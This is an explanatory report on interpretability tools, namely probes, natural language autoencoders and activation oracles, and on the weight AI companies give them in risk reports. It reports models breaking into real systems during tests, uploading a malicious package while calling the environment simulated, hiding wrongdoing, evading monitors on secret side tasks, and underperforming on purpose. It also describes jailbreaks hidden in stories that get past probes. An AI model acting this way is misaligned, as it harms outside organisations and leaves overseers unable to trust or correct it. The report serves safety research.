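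For the login function, an investigator would want to know whether the model failed to detect the flaw or detected it but didn't report it. A path from a "code injection" feature to features for withholding information would suggest the second explanation, especially if suppressing the withholding features made the model report the flaw. If the graph contained no such path, both explanations would remain possible, because the path could run through an error node.

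## Probes and text readouts of model activations

Probes are among the simplest interpretability methods and among the few in routine commercial use. Google DeepMind runs them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has built a similar filter for Claude. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in English, so they can express far more than probes. Their descriptions sometimes include things that the model leaves out of its replies, but they are hard to verify.

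### From token scores to a decision

Probes became popular between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, as a way to find out what information a layer contains, such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical roles of its words. A company that uses a probe as a filter also needs a single decision about each prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a simple design that scores every token and takes the average:

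s = (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ) / n + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations for the n tokens at one layer. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability that the prompt is an attack. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the loss, which is −ln p for a known attack and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless prompt. For example, a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the prompt is an attack and 2.13 if it is harmless, so training strongly discourages confident mistakes.

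The filter acts when p exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The DeepMind team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. These weights suit a filter because almost all requests are harmless. A team trying to rule out a hidden goal would have to give misses much more weight and accept more false alarms from the same probe.

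### Long prompts and disguised attacks

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using kinds of prompts that differed from the training data. They compared the probes with language models that read and judged each prompt. They chose one probe design, the "selected probe", for further experiments.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
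| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks hidden in a story | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe looks usable on short prompts but is useless on long ones. The long prompts contained whole code repositories, often hundreds of thousands of tokens, with the harmful request somewhere among them. If 100 tokens of a request score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

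The selected probe is a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This keeps harmless code elsewhere in the prompt from diluting the attack, but every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. Another design, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44 percent of the harmless long prompts.

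Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short prompts, since training on long ones took about 22 times the resources. Its result on long prompts is therefore good evidence that a better design can cope with a change in prompt length. But the probe did not cope when a language model hid the attacks in stories, and missed more than two in five of them. The team concedes that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

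Probes are still attractive because they need little compute. They reuse activations the model has already computed, and the best probes use less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as a language model. The team also tested a combination that used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

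### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic's system also uses a probe to decide which conversations need further checking. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations from all of a model's layers to detect harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

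Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scored conversations without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier version in which a language model examined everything.

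The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a small language model did, but the two tended to make different mistakes. Their predictions on attempted jailbreaks agreed less closely than two language models' predictions did, so combining them caught more attacks. This is evidence for Nanda's argument that developers should combine imperfect safeguards, at least when people can check the answers.

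A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is low for a misuse filter, but at a million conversations a day it produces 500 refusals. Even if only one in a hundred were a mistake, there would be five mistakes a day, whereas Grosse's safety case allows its monitor about five a year.

### Learning the format instead of the property

A probe learns to separate two sets of examples, and it can use any difference between them to do so. A probe for evaluation awareness, for instance, usually learns to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary conversations. Benchmark questions often have a rigid format, such as four options labelled A to D, and the probe can get a nearly perfect score by detecting that format.

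*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format by rewriting ordinary requests as benchmark questions and adding test material in conversational form. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that a probe on a small Llama model classified as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training with both formats on both sides |
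|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test material | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary conversational requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe had learned to recognise the format. Better training data largely corrected this, but the corrected probe may have learned to recognise a particular dataset instead, because all the conversational test material consisted of opening lines from one dialogue dataset. When Devbunova tried both probes on 920 prompts from well-known safety tests, neither classified any of them as an evaluation.

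Deception probes have a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors were trained on data that taught them to detect lies instead. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often gave false alarms when a model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting a deceptive line as an actor. In each case, the model says something false without trying to mislead anyone. In the toy safety case, a probe that detects lies might miss a model that deceives the programmer with true but irrelevant remarks about variable names.

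### How a natural language autoencoder works

Unlike a probe, an NLA produces a general description of an activation, so nobody has to choose a property in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. They insert an activation h into the first copy, the verbaliser, at a point where it would normally receive a word, and it writes a short description z. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error:

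loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor, whose output is R(z), learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

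The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. When the team started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read passages of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of those summaries.

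The descriptions can provide useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions of one such conversation kept referring to Russian well before the model wrote any. The team suspected faulty training data and, following this lead, confirmed it by finding examples with a prompt translated into English but an answer still in its original language.

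### Measuring evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to look for unstated evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if another language model judged that at least one description referred to a test.

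As a control, the team applied this procedure to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding. It flagged two (4 percent), both about designing evaluations, and the team treated this rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions during coding, 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1 percent on ordinary conversations with users.

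The higher figures are clearly above the noise, but a figure just over 5 percent isn't. Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Small errors also add up because a single description is enough to flag a transcript. If the judge wrongly saw a reference to a test in one description per thousand, it would flag about 5 percent of transcripts with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

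The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a scenario where the model could commit blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test. The measure sampled only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons, and warn that a result of 20 percent does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time.

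In two further checks, steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that the measure would respond the same way if the activations represented how artificial a prompt was, or its benchmark formatting, rather than a belief about being tested.

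Devbunova's results make this a strong objection. In one of the realistic rewrites, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone in a laboratory, so the format changed along with the realism. The judge also counted a description as showing test awareness if it described a task as "consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that anyone was testing it.

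To check whether a probe detects evaluation awareness, researchers need to know when a model really recognises a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to make this known by training a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, but ten linear probes and two other kinds of method did not consistently do better than chance.

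The study shows that a good score on benchmark questions and chat is little evidence of how well a method works for this use. It does not prove that the methods would fail on an ordinary model, because the researchers built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may differ. The study did not include NLAs.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A researcher can ask an oracle directly whether a model thinks it is being tested, but the question itself can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percent, and the oracles sometimes gave invented explanations with complete confidence.

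### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

NLAs invent things too. One description of a poem about a carrot quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the poem. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's checkable claims were right 64 percent of the time when they concerned the theme of a text, 28 percent for people and things in it, and 24 percent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens, so Anthropic's auditors look for repeated themes. But these checks cover only claims about the text, and nobody can look up whether the model was planning to mislead a user.

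Activations can be reconstructed well from false descriptions, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is broadly right. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* tested this on a small open model by initially training an NLA on false summaries written by Claude. The NLA captured 68 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 percent for a normally trained one, even though 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. It usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor most of the information it needed. Both NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's descriptions are mostly false.

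*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a related weakness in an NLA for an open model. The test used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The NLA's own description scored higher than a description of a different activation in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2 percent of the time. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

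For the login function, an NLA's description could correctly identify the topic of the activations as a code review with a database query. The safety team also needs to know whether the model missed the flaw or noticed it and decided not to mention it, but the reconstruction error might be almost the same with either claim in the description.

Better training may make the descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that performance on some tests with known answers declined late in training, while the reconstructions kept improving. A company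 that judged an NLA by its reconstructions alone could therefore end up using a worse one.

### The auditing benchmark

A model with a planted hidden motive allows a more direct test of whether NLAs help to find such motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the model that Marks and others had trained to secretly exploit scoring biases. An AI agent questioned the model and used various tools to look for the cause of its odd behavior. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

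Anthropic reports that the agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is an improvement on a hard task, and it matters because a company may not know which training data caused a problem.

The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for the biases, an advantage that ordinary auditors would lack. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text that did not mention the scoring systems. The NLA also did not help when the agent could search the early training data that described the biases, because searching worked well by itself.

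NLAs may help less with ordinary behaviour than with a planted motive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a language model predicted whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation-based tools, including NLAs, than with the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where a change altered the behaviour.

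Compute also limits how much text an NLA can cover. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token code review would take about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe can score every token of every conversation, but only for the property it was trained to detect.

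### What deployment shows

Even for an established use, deployment measures false alarms much better than misses. Anthropic's month of live traffic was a good test of its filter's running cost and refusal rate, but it could not show how many harmful conversations the filter missed, because nobody knew how many there were. To look for misses, Anthropic needed a separate test, in which people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the filter and found one serious weakness.

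A claim that a model has no hidden goal would be much stronger, even if it relied on the same kind of probe. Experts can read a prompt and agree that it asks for help with an attack, so developers can collect thousands of labelled examples and have a second system check the uncertain cases. They have no such examples of naturally arising hidden goals. The adversary also changes, from a user who cannot see the activations to the model that produces them. A probe's record in the easier setting therefore doesn't establish its maturity in the harder one, just as NASA's technology is at level 9 in Earth orbit but level 4 on Venus.

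Anthropic has used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Repeated use is reasonable evidence that auditors find the descriptions helpful, and the company says it tries to confirm findings from them by other means. But this safeguard doesn't cover problems that the descriptions miss. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of a suspicious description as clearing the model.

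The auditing benchmark gives a rough idea of how little evidence such an absence would provide. Suppose again that 10 percent of models have a hidden goal, and that an audit with an NLA finds 15 percent of those models and raises no false alarms. A model that passes still has about an 8.6 percent chance of having a hidden goal. The 15 percent comes from a single planted test model and a demanding definition of success, so the true detection rate could be higher or lower, and auditing more ordinary models would not reveal it.

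## How much weight AI companies give interpretability when releasing models

Before releasing several recent models, Anthropic examined them with sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders. A company can use a method in an audit without relying on it. One way to tell how much weight it gave evidence from a model's internals is to ask whether it would have reached the same conclusion without that evidence.

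Most of the detailed examples come from Anthropic, which publishes two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each new model and describes its abilities and behaviour. A risk report covers the company's security and monitoring and all its models, including those it uses only internally, and assigns a level of risk. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company said it expected to publish a new one every three to six months.

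### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. During safety tests, the model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour there was weak evidence of how it would behave with real users. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that seemed to represent evaluation awareness. When they suppressed these directions by steering, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

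In the code review example, a tester might give the model 100 functions that each contain a flaw. If the model reports 98 of the flaws normally and 94 with the "this is a test" direction suppressed, the difference suggests that recognising the test had improved its behaviour. But steering can also make a model worse at reading code, so the tester would need to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same strength. If those also lowered the score to 94, the drop would not be evidence of evaluation awareness.

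Evidence from the model's internals changed how Anthropic could interpret its own tests. Without the steering experiment, the company would have known that the model often mentioned being tested, but would have had little idea how much this mattered. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named the work among the case studies that most influenced his view of how to do interpretability.

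The experiment also required relatively little of interpretability. The researchers changed one thing inside the model and then observed its outputs, as in any behavioural test. They did not have to read the model's goals or list its features. The result did not stop the release, though a much larger rise in misbehaviour presumably could have.

### The first sabotage risk report

In autumn 2025 Anthropic published a 60-page report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, for example by tampering with safety experiments or stealing a copy of itself. The report concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. Bowman said the work took about six months and involved gathering information from hundreds of people. Claude Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so the report could justify keeping the model in use but came too late to affect its release.

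Bowman called the document a risk report because "safety case" implies the rigour of other industries, where engineers can draw on decades of experience and failure statistics. He hoped AI safety would reach that standard, but did not think it had.

Anthropic had originally planned to make three largely independent arguments:

- **Capability:** the model is not able to commit catastrophic sabotage.
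- **Alignment:** the model does not intend to, as shown by behavioural tests and perhaps interpretability.
- **Control:** if the model tried, people would notice and stop it in time.

This plan is attractive because its conclusion would fail only if all three arguments failed. If each had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand.

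None of the three arguments was strong enough. Bowman thought the capability argument was becoming dubious, since current models could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. The control argument needed monitoring infrastructure that neither Anthropic nor its competitors had fully built. The alignment argument came closest. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation pushed a model out of its normal character.

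The team instead described nine representative pathways to catastrophe and made a few dozen smaller claims about the model and its safeguards. For each pathway, it wrote a couple of pages on how those claims combined to keep the risk low. In the 2024 sketch, by contrast, interpretability supplied the main evidence. The published format allowed weak evidence from the model's internals to be useful without supporting the whole argument, but it also made it harder for readers to tell how the argument would change if Anthropic removed that evidence.

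Bowman found that writing the report was a good way to decide what to research next. The company could learn, for instance, that an interpretability method it had neglected would make one part of the argument much stronger. This is a good reason for companies to attempt risk reports while the methods are still immature, since it's hard to see where a method would help until the argument is written out.

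### Several person-weeks on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used interpretability more widely on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as "practical tools" for investigating behaviour. The assessment found some increases in misbehaviour, such as taking risky actions without permission, but none affected the decision to deploy the model.

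Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published shortly after the launch, set out the company's reasoning about sabotage. It distinguished two ways in which a model might be dangerous. A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue that goal across many kinds of interaction and try to keep it secret. A model with context-dependent misalignment would pursue a misaligned goal only in a narrow set of situations and would not hide it elsewhere.

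Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation, working partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught a coherent goal that was active in many contexts. It did not think they were likely to have caught misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

Sampling alone would produce this difference. Anthropic's later *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) suggested measuring coherence as the fraction of possible inputs that would set off misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability tools. A goal that is active on one input in ten will almost certainly be active somewhere in 100 randomly chosen transcripts, but the chance falls to about 1 percent for a goal active on one input in 10,000. Better methods for reading activations would not help an investigator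 who never looked at a transcript where the goal was active.

A rough calculation shows how much a clean result could add. Suppose other evidence has already reduced the chance of a coherent misaligned goal to 2 percent, and the investigation would catch 75 percent of such goals with no false alarms. Finding nothing would then lower the chance to about 0.5 percent. If the investigation would catch only 10 percent of narrower problems, finding nothing would lower a 2 percent chance of such a problem to only 1.8 percent.

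The first reduction is substantial, but 75 percent is only one possible reading of "likely", and Anthropic gave no measured detection rate for the investigation. The reduction would also be smaller if the interpretability researchers tended to miss the same goals that the earlier tests missed.

### Where internal evidence fits in the Opus 4.6 argument

Anthropic said it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying the model alone. It compared this with neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in people, and looked for agreement among several kinds of evidence.

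The argument had four main claims: (1) Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to produce a dangerous coherent goal, (2) the company's alignment assessment had found no sign of such a goal, (3) the model was probably incapable of hiding one from that assessment, and (4) the model's limited abilities would make ambitious sabotage difficult under the company's safeguards. Interpretability contributed to the second claim and was one of seven kinds of evidence listed for the third.

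Some other evidence for the third claim came from a test in which Anthropic told the model to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main task. When a monitor could read the model's reasoning, the model succeeded without being noticed 18 percent of the time. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal would very probably be caught over many attempts. It acknowledged that the test was not strong evidence, partly because it had not trained the model to do its best.

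Anthropic then considered eight pathways to catastrophe and rated how much each safeguard or finding reduced the risk. These are four of them:

| Pathway | How often the model would have to misbehave | Evidence that it lacks the inclination | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing poor work on safety research across many projects | Often | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a particular piece of safety research | Rarely | Moderate | Moderate |
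| Running a hidden copy of itself inside the company | Moderately often | Moderate | Weak |
| Distorting decisions in a major government | Often | Strong | Weak |

The case for ruling out the first and last pathways depends most on evidence about the model's inclinations, because monitoring would do little to stop them. Both also require frequent misbehaviour, so a model that followed either one would probably have the kind of broad goal that the interpretability researchers had a good chance of catching. But sabotaging one crucial experiment requires only a few bad actions, which a narrower problem might produce.

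Anthropic said that its expectations from before training, its alignment findings, its safeguards and its capability findings were all "load-bearing" for most pathways. It did not separately describe interpretability as load-bearing. Anthropic would therefore probably have reached the same conclusion, with slightly less confidence, without the several person-weeks of internal investigation.

The weight AI companies give interpretability could change without any progress in the field. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on the model's limits, such as its tendency to make careless mistakes. As those limits disappear, the company will need either stronger safeguards or better evidence about the model's goals.

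### How often the audits caught planted test models

The best evidence about Anthropic's detection rate comes from planted test models. Anthropic described these results in the Opus 4.6 report:

| Models examined | Result |
|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned and hard to expose | Human investigators identified the problem and its cause |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to show ten different odd behaviours | An automated audit identified seven |
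| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, trained to be subtly misaligned | The automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparison models |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic, and two sound models | A person working with an AI agent caught all three and flagged neither sound model |

The company concluded that its methods caught at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours it had studied. That is a fair summary of the table, but the planted models were easier to examine than Opus 4.6 because they were less capable and only the Haiku model had been trained extensively to make its flaw hard to discover. One of the three behaviours that the automated audit missed, quietly underperforming on research, was also relevant to the real risk and is easy to mistake for a lack of skill.

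Two sound models are too few to establish a false alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still clear both a quarter of the time. In the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, reviewers also found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, though less of it. Anthropic attributed this to how it had trained them.

These exercises tested whole audits or their behavioural parts. A high score is evidence for the audit, but it does not show how much interpretability contributed. To measure that, the company would have to repeat the same audits with and without the interpretability tools, and include enough sound models to count false alarms.

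### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of steering

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a larger jump in ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company held its first 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. In April 2026 it gave access to a small group of partners instead of releasing the model generally, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Internal evidence about the model's goals did not determine that decision.

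Interpretability contributed more to understanding the model than to deciding who could use it. Researchers monitored internal activations across many training transcripts and studied the features involved in destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. Early versions of the model had sometimes acted recklessly to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done.

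Anthropic also repeated the steering experiment. In the risk update, it reported that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. This was in line with its previous models. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

Anthropic explained that it could not rely on this result alone because it had no direct evidence that steering would reveal a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. Published research by Hua and colleagues gave some support for the technique in general, but nobody had shown that it worked in Anthropic's own tests. The company also had not used steering in its most realistic audits, which gave the model real software tools in an isolated environment.

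Anthropic's main protection against misleading tests was to monitor employees' real use of the model. Evaluation awareness cannot distort this evidence in the same way, because the work is real. But employees seldom put a model in extreme or hostile situations, so for those Anthropic relied on its audits, with steering as some evidence that the model was not behaving well only because it was being tested.

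This gives steering a clearer role in the argument than the open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic judged that real use and steering together were enough to make the risk from evaluation awareness low. Without the steering results, the conclusion about ordinary work inside the company would hardly change, but the conclusion about unusual situations would depend on audits that the model might have recognised as tests.

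Anthropic also disclosed that its alignment audit failed to detect one planted test model. This shows that a model can pass the audit and still have a serious flaw, though a single miss is not enough to estimate the audit's detection rate.

The company also found a problem with another source of evidence, the model's private written reasoning. It tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, because such training could teach the model to write reassuring thoughts. A technical error let this reasoning affect the reward in 8 percent of training episodes, which may have made it less trustworthy. That is a reason to examine activations as well, but it does not make the methods for examining them more accurate.

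Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model as very low, but higher than for its predecessors.

### A higher risk rating after real incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during three cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth case. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

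In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after the incidents. The evidence that changed the rating came from what models had done in the real world.

The card refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, in which the argument about hidden problems has a more explicit structure. Anthropic claims there that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and gives four supporting claims:

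- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

Only the last claim depends on examining the finished model. In Anthropic's earlier reports, that examination included interpretability alongside behavioural tests and monitoring of real use.

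This evidence matters because, in the August report, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. The argument that such misalignment is absent therefore has to be strong. The company lists two ways it could be wrong about what its tests reveal. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and there may be narrower forms of misalignment that are harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

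### What Anthropic trusted when it investigated the incidents

In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the incidents, acknowledging that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within the permitted limits.

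This was mainly a failure to test the right situation. Researchers using interpretability tools on the same incomplete tests could easily have missed the problem too. Better tools might detect some sign of recklessness in ordinary transcripts, but researchers would have to demonstrate this for the specific tool.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company thought it should have avoided strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its statements.

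Two behavioural experiments contributed most to this change. In the first, researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. In the second experiment, the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge this, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

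Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder and the template lens to look for a mismatch between the model's statements and its activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

In sentences where the model called the environment simulated, 11.6 percent of token positions had activations resembling those for words such as "probably" and "perhaps", compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested it was real. These results are consistent with the model privately doubting that the environment was simulated, but Anthropic considered them inconclusive on their own.

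A third result shows how difficult these descriptions are to interpret. When the model answered follow-up questions by insisting that its actions were harmless, about 4 percent of its answers produced consistent descriptions of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". These might reveal the motive behind the answer, or they might only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

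Anthropic said that it trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers had the most experience interpreting them. It was less certain about interpretability and about replaying edited transcripts, both of which depend on technical choices and leave more room for interpretation. That ranking is understandable but uncomfortable, because written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. A new monitor that read the models' reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

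Anthropic's conclusion that the model had reasoned in a biased way would very probably stand without the interpretability results, because the behavioural experiments support it well. Those experiments could not show whether the model knew that its claims were doubtful, and the internal evidence only weakly indicated that it did.

### Test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

By November 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability evidence to report how widespread evaluation awareness had become. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that evidence from the tools linked the audited model's recognition that it was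 being tested to a particular choice it had made.

Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures from the system card. While crediting Anthropic with a serious effort to measure the problem, cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

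The missing estimate matters to anyone relying on the audit. For example, if the audit found misbehaviour in 1 percent of all transcripts, but the model behaved perfectly in the 43 percent where it recognised a test, the rate in the other 57 percent would be about 1.75 percent. The audit would then have understated the problem by less than half. The error could be much larger if the model mainly recognised the tests most likely to elicit misbehaviour. Awareness might instead have affected only minor choices and made no difference to harmful behaviour.

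The steering experiments on earlier models were an attempt to measure this effect. Measuring how often awareness appears cannot replace them, particularly since the tools may not distinguish a belief about being tested from an unrealistic style of prompt. Still, the 43 percent figure is a good reason not to accept the results of behavioural audits without question. Internal evidence can increase or reduce confidence in a release argument, and it may be more reliable when it reduces confidence.

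### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

The incidents and the growth of hidden reasoning both influenced the change in priorities that Lindsey announced on 3 December. Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on the practical work of monitoring models for misalignment that they do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from their training.

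One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If more of a model's thinking happens only in its activations, people who read its written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Another reason is the demand for investigations after something goes wrong, since these often depend on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

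Investigation and monitoring require interpretability methods of different maturity. An investigator can check an explanation by editing the transcript, as Anthropic did in September, but a monitor needs a known detection rate and a low false alarm rate.

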